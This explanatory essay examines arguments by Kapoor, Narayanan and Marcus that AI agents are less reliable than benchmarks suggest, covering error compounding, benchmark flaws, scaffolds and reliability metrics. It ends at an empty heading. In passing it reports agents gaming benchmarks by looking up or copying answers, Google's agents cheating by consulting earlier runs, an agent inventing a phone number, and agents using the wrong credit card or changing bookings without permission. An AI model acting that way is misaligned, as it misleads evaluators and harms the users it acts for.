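# The case that AI agents are unreliable and overhyped: Kapoor, Narayanan and Marcus

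## Why do Kapoor, Narayanan and Marcus doubt AI agents?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings with limited supervision. Most current agents run on large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Since 2024, some researchers and commentators have argued that these agents are less dependable than their test scores and demonstrations suggest. The best known are Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Kapoor and Narayanan base their argument on measurements of how agents behave, while Marcus relies on his view of what language models are.

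### What an agent is

A traveller might ask an AI agent to book a cheap morning flight to Lisbon on Friday, with one bag. A language model alone can only write text, so a developer wraps it in a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let the model take actions, store information and use other software. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools, such as a browser and a payment form. The model outputs a command to search an airline's site, the scaffold runs the search and returns the results, and the model outputs the next command. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) means the same arrangement when, in a guide to programming with agents, he calls a coding agent a "harness" for a model.

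Being an agent is a matter of degree. Under the older textbook definition, anything that perceives its environment and acts on it is an agent, including a thermostat. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reviews more recent definitions and identifies three groups of factors that make a system more agentic. The first is the environment and the goal. A system is more agentic if it faces many kinds of task, several parties with a stake, a long time to act and unexpected changes, and if it isn't told how to reach its goal. The second is the user's role, since a system is more agentic if it takes requests in plain language and acts with little supervision. The third is system design, which covers tools, planning, and whether the model or a fixed program decides what happens next. A system that books flights and pays with the traveller's card without asking is far more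 agentic than one in which a fixed program calls the model only to read the dates out of an email.

### Who the critics are

Kapoor and Narayanan became known for *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter and then a 2024 book about AI that does not do what its sellers promise. In September 2025 they renamed the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, after an essay that had drawn far more attention than their other work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that their focus had moved from AI's present effects to its medium-term future. They mainly argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that deployment is slow and leaves society many chances to steer. They still consider this "normal" technology important. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan (2026)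 said "We're not AI skeptics" and compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution.

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought, objects to the industry's basic approach. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that the industry had invested about half a trillion dollars on the mistaken premise that making models bigger would be enough to produce general intelligence.

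### Capable but not reliable

In the summer of 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter distinguished between capability and reliability, and most of their later work on agents is based on this distinction. *New paper* (2024) said that models were already capable enough for many of the jobs people want an assistant to do, but not reliable enough to make successful products. Capability is what an agent can do, usually measured as its average success rate on a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it does those things. The post's examples of failure were two pocket devices, the Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin, which were supposed to reduce people's dependence on phones but turned out to be slow and unreliable.

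Narayanan later illustrated the difference with an agent that scores 70%. It might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, and then a company can use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which makes it close to useless for unattended work. The benchmarks his team examined gave both agents the same score. (When the team measured the two properties separately, reliability had risen much more slowly than capability.)

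None of this implies that agents must fail. The 2024 post said it was "too early to tell" whether agents were all hype, and described its authors as cautiously optimistic. It also suggested that work on reliability could open up new uses even if the models themselves stopped improving.

### How errors compound

According to the same post, a flight-booking agent may call its model dozens of times. If each call has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, the whole system is too unreliable to use.

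If an agent gets each step of a *t*-step task right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, it completes the task with probability *p^t*.

| Success per step | Over 30 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 55% | 13% | about 0 | 34 |
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
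| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

An agent that looks nearly perfect on a one-step test can therefore almost always fail on a long job. But the last column also gives reason for optimism, because each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that gains that look trivial on short tests can greatly extend what a model can finish.

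Real agents violate both of the formula's assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues spell out, following the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The formula holds only if every step has the same independent chance of error and the agent never corrects a mistake.

When the first assumption is violated, results can be worse than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost every model got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' chat histories so that a chosen share of the earlier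 answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the next answer was to be wrong, and this happened with larger models too.

"Thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect. They also completed far more steps when the test put many into one turn. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not manage four steps, while GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 2,100. But *LEAD* (2026) still describes accuracy dropping quickly on long puzzles made of simple steps, and describes larger models as only a partial solution.

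Agents can improve their results by correcting their own mistakes. An agent that enters the wrong date when booking a flight, for example, can notice it on the confirmation page and go back. Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that newer models adapted to mistakes, while an early GPT-4 agent tended to repeat the action that had not worked. The evidence on unaided self-correction is more mixed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 got 66% of its first answers right and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model got 94% right but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. This may be because the few errors a strong model still makes are the hard ones.

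A scaffold can also correct a model's errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With twenty disks it takes just over a million moves, and ordinary models fail at around six disks. The scaffold used a fresh model call for each move, which received only the information needed for that move. It threw out answers with signs of trouble, such as bad formatting, and kept sampling until one answer led its rivals by *k* votes. If there is a single competing wrong answer, the winner is correct with probability *p^k* / (*p^k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million. The system made all the moves without an error, using fairly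 small models.

The method depends on conditions that flight booking meets less well. The researchers fixed in advance what counted as a step, and at each step the right answer had to be more likely than any wrong one. Voting removes random errors, but if the model misreads the traveller's wishes in the same way every time, the vote will select that misreading.

### What longer tasks show

Towers of Hanoi is a toy problem, so a better test of compounding is whether success on realistic tasks falls with length as *p^t* predicts. Most of the evidence comes from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's data well. On that model, doubling the length of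 a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents recovered poorly from earlier mistakes.

Ord has since changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that lets the risk of failure change as a task goes on, and found that the risk fell for every model. Ord accepted the result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty for the length of task agents can complete 99% of the time, and much useful work needs that level of reliability.

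In the newest analysis, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) weakened both readings by proving that these curves cannot show whether risk falls within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape even if the risk within each task is constant, because the longer tasks that an agent still completes are disproportionately the easy ones. Running the same task several times gives more information. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's estimates are evidence against a falling risk, but they rest on assumptions that the data cannot test. In the newer data, the answer depends on the source of the human completion times.

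METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that agents are more reliable on some tasks than others. METR ran an agent using GPT-5 six times on each task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, more than nine in ten of these tasks would show mixed results. So the agent's failures were largely concentrated in particular tasks. That is the more useful of the two situations in Narayanan's 70% example, provided the user can tell in advance which tasks those are. The compounding argument is a good reason to distrust a long chain of unchecked steps, but it does not hold as a general law about agents.

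### Marcus's diagnosis

Marcus also uses the compounding argument, but as only one step in a longer case. He set out that case most fully in the summer of 2025, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025).

1. Language models work by mimicry. They reproduce the kinds of words people use while carrying out a task, without what Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have called deep understanding.
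2. They lack a dependable model of the world. An agent has "no concept of what it means to delete a database".
3. Whether it commits such a blunder therefore depends on what it happens to imitate, and sometimes the imitation goes wrong.
4. Agents' tasks have many steps, and each is another chance for an error of this kind.
5. Larger models will not supply the missing understanding, and neither will a wrapper around the same model. Reliable agents need "neurosymbolic" AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules and symbols, with rich world models at its centre.

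The first two premises are about what goes on inside a model, but Marcus supports them mainly by pointing to mistakes, which can have other causes. The models in Sinha and colleagues' adding test, for example, had the right plan and all the facts, and still made mistakes carrying out the plan.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which is also the easiest to attack. If the first three premises are true, a model will sometimes make senseless errors, but other parts of the system may still be able to catch them. Meyerson and colleagues' system made a million correct moves using small models, whatever those models understood about disks and pegs. In the flight example, ordinary code can compare the date on the ticket with the date in the request, but it cannot check whether this traveller would rather pay 40 euros more than change planes at midnight. Marcus's argument is strongest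 for jobs like that, where nobody can write down a test for success. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that agents struggled in "messier" settings that lacked clear feedback.

### The forecasts and their record

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, published on 1 January 2025, Marcus predicted with high confidence that agents would be "endlessly hyped" that year but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". Later that month, he wrote that 2025 would bring only demos. He expected agents to be worth trillions of dollars eventually, but not in 2025, 2026 or 2027, and "probably not this decade, except in narrow use cases".

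By the summer, Marcus thought events supported his forecast. Google's assistant Astra was open only to selected testers, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent with a warning that it could still make mistakes. In a Carnegie Mellon benchmark of office work, agents failed 70% of the time on some tasks, and in a bookkeeping test built on a year of real transactions, their errors accumulated month after month. Reviewing the whole year, he counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence forecasts as correct, including the one about agents.

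He was grading himself, but the grade is fair for most office work in 2025. Newport reached a similar verdict in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, and described ChatGPT agent spending fourteen minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu. Newport also noted that programming was an exception, since other kinds of work got no equivalent of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Calling agents "demos" was already wrong for programmers by the end of the year. The software engineer Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" in October 2025 and said two months later that they were "rocking the profession". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats this reversal as typical of the field.

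Marcus's longer-range forecast has fared worse. In early 2025 the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and this is the second of the years Marcus had ruled out. His exception for narrow uses would save the forecast only if software development counted as narrow, which is a stretch.

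His better defence is that he said "reliable". A time horizon is the length of task an agent completes half the time. In METR's original study, the horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. If that ratio has held, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success means roughly three or four hours at 80%. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. For work outside software, his forecast of "probably not this decade" still has three years left.

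### Marcus on coding agents

Marcus accepts that coding agents work. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written in April 2026 after Claude Code's source code leaked, he used the title to describe Claude Code and counted it as support for his own position. He wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." At its centre he found a 3,167-line file, much of it a huge set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He considered this classical symbolic AI and argued that Anthropic had used it because a pure language model was too erratic for the job.

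This argument is partly right. Fixed code around a model does catch errors, as the Towers of Hanoi result shows, and an agent's success doesn't prove that the model could have succeeded alone. But every agent combines a model with a scaffold of conventional code. ChatGPT agent, which Marcus had judged a disappointment nine months earlier, came with browsers and a terminal, so the combination alone cannot explain why Claude Code succeeded and ChatGPT agent did not. It also cannot explain the gains in Sinha and colleagues' test, where larger models and longer reasoning extended the work a model could do without a scaffold. Marcus himself calls Claude Code far from perfect and regards its hand-written rules as only a starting point, with the world models still to come.

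In October 2026 Marcus wanted open-ended agents with internet access withdrawn from the market. A month later, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeated that language models are unreliable and follow instructions poorly, but allowed that they might be improving. He now doubted whether they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He also conceded that he had misjudged the timing, since the industry's high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

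## Do benchmark scores and demonstrations show what agents can do?

Developers usually back their claims about agents with a benchmark score (the share of a fixed set of tasks that the agent gets right) or a demonstration of one impressive piece of work. In July 2024, *AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues, argued that agent benchmarks rewarded needless expense and shortcuts, and that researchers had drawn wrong conclusions from them about which designs worked.

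### Paying for accuracy

The paper's main experiment used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with a few example tests, and further tests decide whether the final answer is right. The team re-ran three agents with high published scores. When a solution fails an example test, LDB debugs the program, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion makes the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. The team compared them with three much simpler baselines:

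- Retry asks the same model again, up to five times, until a solution passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same, but gradually raises the model's "temperature", a setting that makes its output more random.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time a solution fails.

| Agent | Accuracy (mean of five runs) | Cost of all 164 problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
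| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 alone, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

The best agent was not significantly more accurate than the warming baseline. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The team knew of no earlier paper that had compared a new agent with these baselines on HumanEval, so researchers may have credited planning and reflection with gains that came from retrying.

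This is why cost matters even to a researcher who doesn't care about money. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right 30% of the time has an 83% chance of producing at least one right answer in five attempts. If a test can pick that answer out, accuracy rises without any improvement in design. The accuracy of AlphaCode, a programming system, rose from nearly 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. A fair comparison of two designs therefore has to account for what each costs to run. HumanEval suits the baselines particularly well, though, because an agent can use its example tests to decide when to stop, and a task like booking a flight has no such test.

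Cost matters in its own right to people choosing a product, and a benchmark can misstate it. NovelQA gives models a whole novel and all the questions about it at once. In that setup, an agent that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as a model that reads the whole book. But readers ask questions one at a time, which makes looking up passages more than 20 times cheaper, with about the same accuracy. The team also showed that developers can design for low cost. On HotPotQA, where answering a question means combining information from several Wikipedia articles, they searched automatically for prompts that were both accurate and short. This cut running costs by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy.

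### Shortcuts and held-out tasks

An agent can also score well because its developers fitted it to the test. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit. In 2024 an agent called STeP led its leaderboard with 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent from WebArena's developers. STeP's developers had written policies for the benchmark's particular tasks. To visit a Reddit user's profile, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. That policy would fail if Reddit changed its addresses, and an agent may use dozens of policies in one task, so small risks of failure would compound. The design suited STeP's developers, who wanted to handle tasks known in advance. But a company looking for an agent to use on unfamiliar websites would learn little from the score.

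The usual protection is a held-out test set, a group of tasks hidden from developers so that they cannot fit an agent to them. *AI Agents That Matter* argued that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the ones developers have seen.

| What the benchmark is meant to cover | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so or planned to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
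| One fixed kind of problem | US school mathematics | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Booking flights after the site's layout changes | Examples that differ from those seen | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Using the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Any domain | Both web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set or planned one. The count involves some guesswork, because many developers had not made clear how general their benchmark was meant to be.

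### Errors in both directions

The team also could not reproduce many published scores. The LATS paper reported 94.4% on HumanEval, but the team's five runs averaged 88.0%. The LDB paper reported 75.0% for GPT-4 alone, while the team measured 89.6%, which left much less room for the agent to improve on it. The LATS and STeP evaluations both counted some failed tasks as successes. WebArena's copy of Reddit limited how often an agent could post, which affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's evaluation. Few papers gave error bars, partly because a single run of an agent on a large benchmark could cost thousands of dollars. The team blamed these problems mainly on the lack of common standards.

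Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built a shared testing system to provide such a standard, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. It runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines and records every model call and its cost. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. In 21 of 36 comparisons, making a model reason for longer did not raise its accuracy.

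The team then used a language model to search the agents' logs. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online, and some had booked flights with the wrong credit card. If a benchmark records only success or failure, an agent that uses the wrong card can get the same zero as one that declines to act, although a customer would much prefer the second.

Improvements in agents also exposed benchmark errors that had made agents look less capable than they were. CORE-Bench, which the same group built, asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data. In December 2025 the group reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that its automatic grader had been rejecting valid answers. Correcting the grades and removing one impossible task raised the best agent's score from 78% to 95%.

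In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. The best agents still scored close to 100% after these problems were fixed. The researchers also ran a version of the test that the 2024 paper had called for, using 19 tasks mostly from fields new to the benchmark, such as physics and engineering. The top five agents scored between 89.5% and 100%. The sample is small, but the results are evidence that, for this kind of work, high scores did not come only from fitting agents to the benchmark.

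Software benchmarks show the same pattern. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in a widely used test of longer programming jobs. One leading model had copied the reference solutions from GitHub, a site that hosts code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Other tasks failed correct work because hidden tests required behaviour that the instructions never mentioned. Without internet access, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired version, though it may have memorised some of the fixes during training, which the new protocol cannot prevent. The critics were right to distrust the old scores, but the repaired test didn't show that the agent was weak.

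Benchmarks also leave out the user, which the 2024 paper gave as another reason scores might be too low. The paper cited an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Nadgir and colleagues later ran a small randomised study in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. They took 2.11 times as long without one. The agent did all the work in 19 of the 25 sessions that used one, so the benefit came mostly from handing over the job, with little need for human correction. The study did not check whether the reproduced results were right.

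### How much the scaffold adds

*AI Agents That Matter* left open whether planning, reflection and debugging help on tasks harder than those in HumanEval. Later studies answer this only indirectly, because they usually replace the whole scaffold, which also changes the instructions and tools.

The same model's score can vary greatly with the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software problems with a scaffold built for that work and 34% with a general-purpose one. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% with a basic scaffold, 48.1% with Claude Code and 61.7% with a third scaffold, Latch. Most of the gains came on tasks with many steps, which gives some support to the idea that elaborate scaffolds help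 with harder work.

But a scaffold that helps one model may hold back another. On the original CORE-Bench, switching from the group's own scaffold to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, yet the slightly older Opus 4.1 did almost ten points better with the group's scaffold. On the corrected benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 51% with the group's scaffold and 95% with OpenAI's Codex, while Opus 4.6 scored 100% with the group's scaffold and 92% with Claude Code. These results undermined the group's assumption that a single scaffold would allow a fair comparison of models. Faulty tasks or settings may have exaggerated Opus 4.5's gain on the original benchmark, since its two scores on the corrected one were much closer, at 82% and 90%.

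Nadgir and colleagues examined the logs and found one reason for such gaps. When a paper's code failed, targeted fixes succeeded 95% of the time and complete rewrites 68%. Agents using the group's scaffold were much more likely to attempt a rewrite.

Complexity does not seem to make a scaffold better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, concludes that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well agents perform on software tasks. *SWE-Serve* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 finished sooner in their makers' own scaffolds than in a minimal one, but scored lower and cost more.

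In some tests the scaffold has little effect on accuracy. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds each and attributed 0.3% of the variation in success to the scaffold, compared with 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. But two of the models solved over 95% of the tasks, which left little room for their scores to improve. The weakest model's score varied by 7.5 points between scaffolds. The scaffold had a larger effect on cost, and one model used twice as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) in one scaffold as in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, also found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

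Researchers disagree about whether scaffolds will matter less as models improve. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes two relevant studies. Starace predicted that better models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the most capable model gained the most from it on the harder questions. Hu and colleagues found that stronger models benefited less from scaffolds on bug repair but more on open-ended programming work. So scaffolds probably still matter most on long, loosely defined jobs.

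None of this isolates the effect of planning or reflection. The closest evidence comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs, where agents that checked their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This correlation may partly reflect tasks that were easier to check.

### From benchmarks to demonstrations

Many recent claims about agents rest on a single long project. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that such projects can show things that benchmarks miss. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, so scores can overstate what agents can do. Scores can also understate it, because benchmarks have small budgets and a trivial obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, can end a run. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an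 agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and judge it by examining what it did. They may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing.

As a first trial, the researchers asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost roughly $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. People stepped in five times, but only once because the agent had failed, when it lost track of its login details. According to the logs, it also invented a phone number for Apple's form, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

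A single success like this shows that the task is possible, but not how often an agent would manage it. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators say exactly what they are testing, record all human help, publish the logs, monitor the agent as it works, do practice runs and report the cost.

Google's best-known demonstration followed only some of this advice. In May 2026, Google (2026) announced that a team of agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash had built a working operating system "from a single prompt". The run used 93 subagents and 15,314 model calls, cost $916.92, and produced a system that could play the video game Doom. Google acknowledged that the system lacked many features of a modern one. It also disclosed that it had added safeguards and started again after agents in an earlier run cheated by consulting conversations from previous attempts.

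In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues credited Google with reporting the cost but found the rest of its evidence weak. Google had not defined what counted as human intervention or said how many attempts it had made. Simple operating systems are a common student project, and plenty of code for them is online, but Google reported no check for copying. It also released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders could not examine the result.

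They also called the "single prompt" claim misleading, because Google's post mentions prompts "many thousands of lines" long. That objection partly misreads the post, which uses the phrase for the standing instructions that organised the team of agents, not for the request to build an operating system. Their related worry that Google may have tuned those instructions to this project still holds. Google said the agents had also built a photo editor and a messaging app, but outsiders cannot check those either.

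Despite these objections, Rabanser and colleagues accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods "without getting stuck or confused". A reader commented on the post that a demonstration nobody could inspect did not support this. That is a fair criticism of Google's run taken alone, but there is better evidence elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues describe a project in which Claude agents spent about $20,000 writing a C compiler, a program that turns source code into a form computers can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and its defects are listed in a public issue tracker.

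But agents that work for a long time do not necessarily produce good work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission and clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and they finished with more than half the budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats and continued with the same approach.

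The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. But the AI reviewers had raised many of the same problems, and a second model in a different scaffold repeated nearly all the failures on one paper. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have since released stronger models.

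## Have agents become more reliable as they became more capable?

A benchmark score is an average, so it does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or whether it can tell that it has failed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, measured such properties separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, and concluded that accuracy had risen quickly but reliability only a little.

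### Four parts of reliability

The researchers took their idea of reliability from industries in which failures can kill people, such as aviation, nuclear power and rail. They found the same four concerns in those industries' standards:

- Consistency means that a system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. Standards for flight software require this.
- Robustness means that it keeps working when conditions change. Aviation regulators require sensor tests in extreme temperatures and turbulence.
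- Predictability means that people can tell when the system is likely to fail, ideally because it warns them. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate the probability of each.
- Safety means that failures do limited harm. Aviation standards aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Engineers usually define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a set time under set conditions. That definition requires a clear notion of failure and a known range of demands, which general-purpose agents lack. An agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule, and it may meet websites and requests that nobody foresaw. Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer their twelve metrics as a working substitute. A high score does not provide the kind of guarantee that an aircraft's certification does.

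### Measuring consistency

The "outcome consistency" metric distinguishes the two kinds of 70% agent in Narayanan's example. The researchers run each task several times and record *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The agent's score is the mean of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose two agents both average 80% on ten tasks. One always solves the same eight and never the other two, so every task contributes 1 and the agent scores 1. The other solves each task 80% of the time, so every task contributes (1.6 − 1)² and the agent scores 0.36.

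The same difference appears between pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt, its pass@5 is 99% and its pass^5 is 8%. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can test five attempts and keep the best, while pass^5 matters to an airline whose agent handles the same request from five customers.

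An earlier preprint miscalculated this metric, an error that four readers reported independently. Its formula gave a task zero unless all the runs agreed, so an agent that succeeded four times in five was rated no more consistent than a coin toss. The preprint reported outcome consistency between 0.30 and 0.75. The corrected results, which also include newer models, range from 0.55 to 0.87. The new formula slightly overstates consistency, because a few runs can agree by chance. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, although its true consistency is zero.

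### The experiment

The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an assistant must answer by browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. The team also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including through a file that contained them.

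Each agent attempted every task five times. To test robustness, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions the way people type, with typos and abbreviations, and changed details such as date formats and field names. The team also injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of the agent's calls to its tools. To test predictability, the team asked each agent after a task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then searched the logs for rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission.

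### What improved and what did not

The Princeton team's public results page, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives each agent's average over the two benchmarks. The results for Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model tested, and GPT-5.5, one of the newest, are as follows.

| Measure (higher is better) | Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% |
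| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Safety (not part of the overall score) | 0.77 | 0.98 |

Calibration improved most. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Older models reported high confidence on tasks they then failed, and newer ones, especially Claude models, do this much less often.

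Discrimination is an agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures. It is scored as the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen success more confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that reports 70% confidence on everything and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. On GAIA, discrimination has barely improved, and some recent models do worse than their predecessors. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent answered 79% of questions correctly but scored only 0.57 for discrimination, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.73. The evidence from τ-bench is less clear. Rabanser and colleagues write in the main text that discrimination there has generally improved, but in an appendix caption they say that most models' confidence carries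 no information about whether they were right.

Consistency hardly changed. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and the time and money they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

Robustness was high from the start, though rewording the instructions still lowered some agents' accuracy, mainly on GAIA. The high scores for handling faults may mean little. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, and each retry is more likely to succeed than the last. Only about one fault in ten would remain, so if the experiments followed the pseudocode, the agents encountered failures in about 2% of their calls.

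Agents also broke fewer rules. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that the model followed the rules in only 36% of τ-bench tasks. Its safety score there was 0.55, compared with 0.96 for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in all models.

### How large is the gap?

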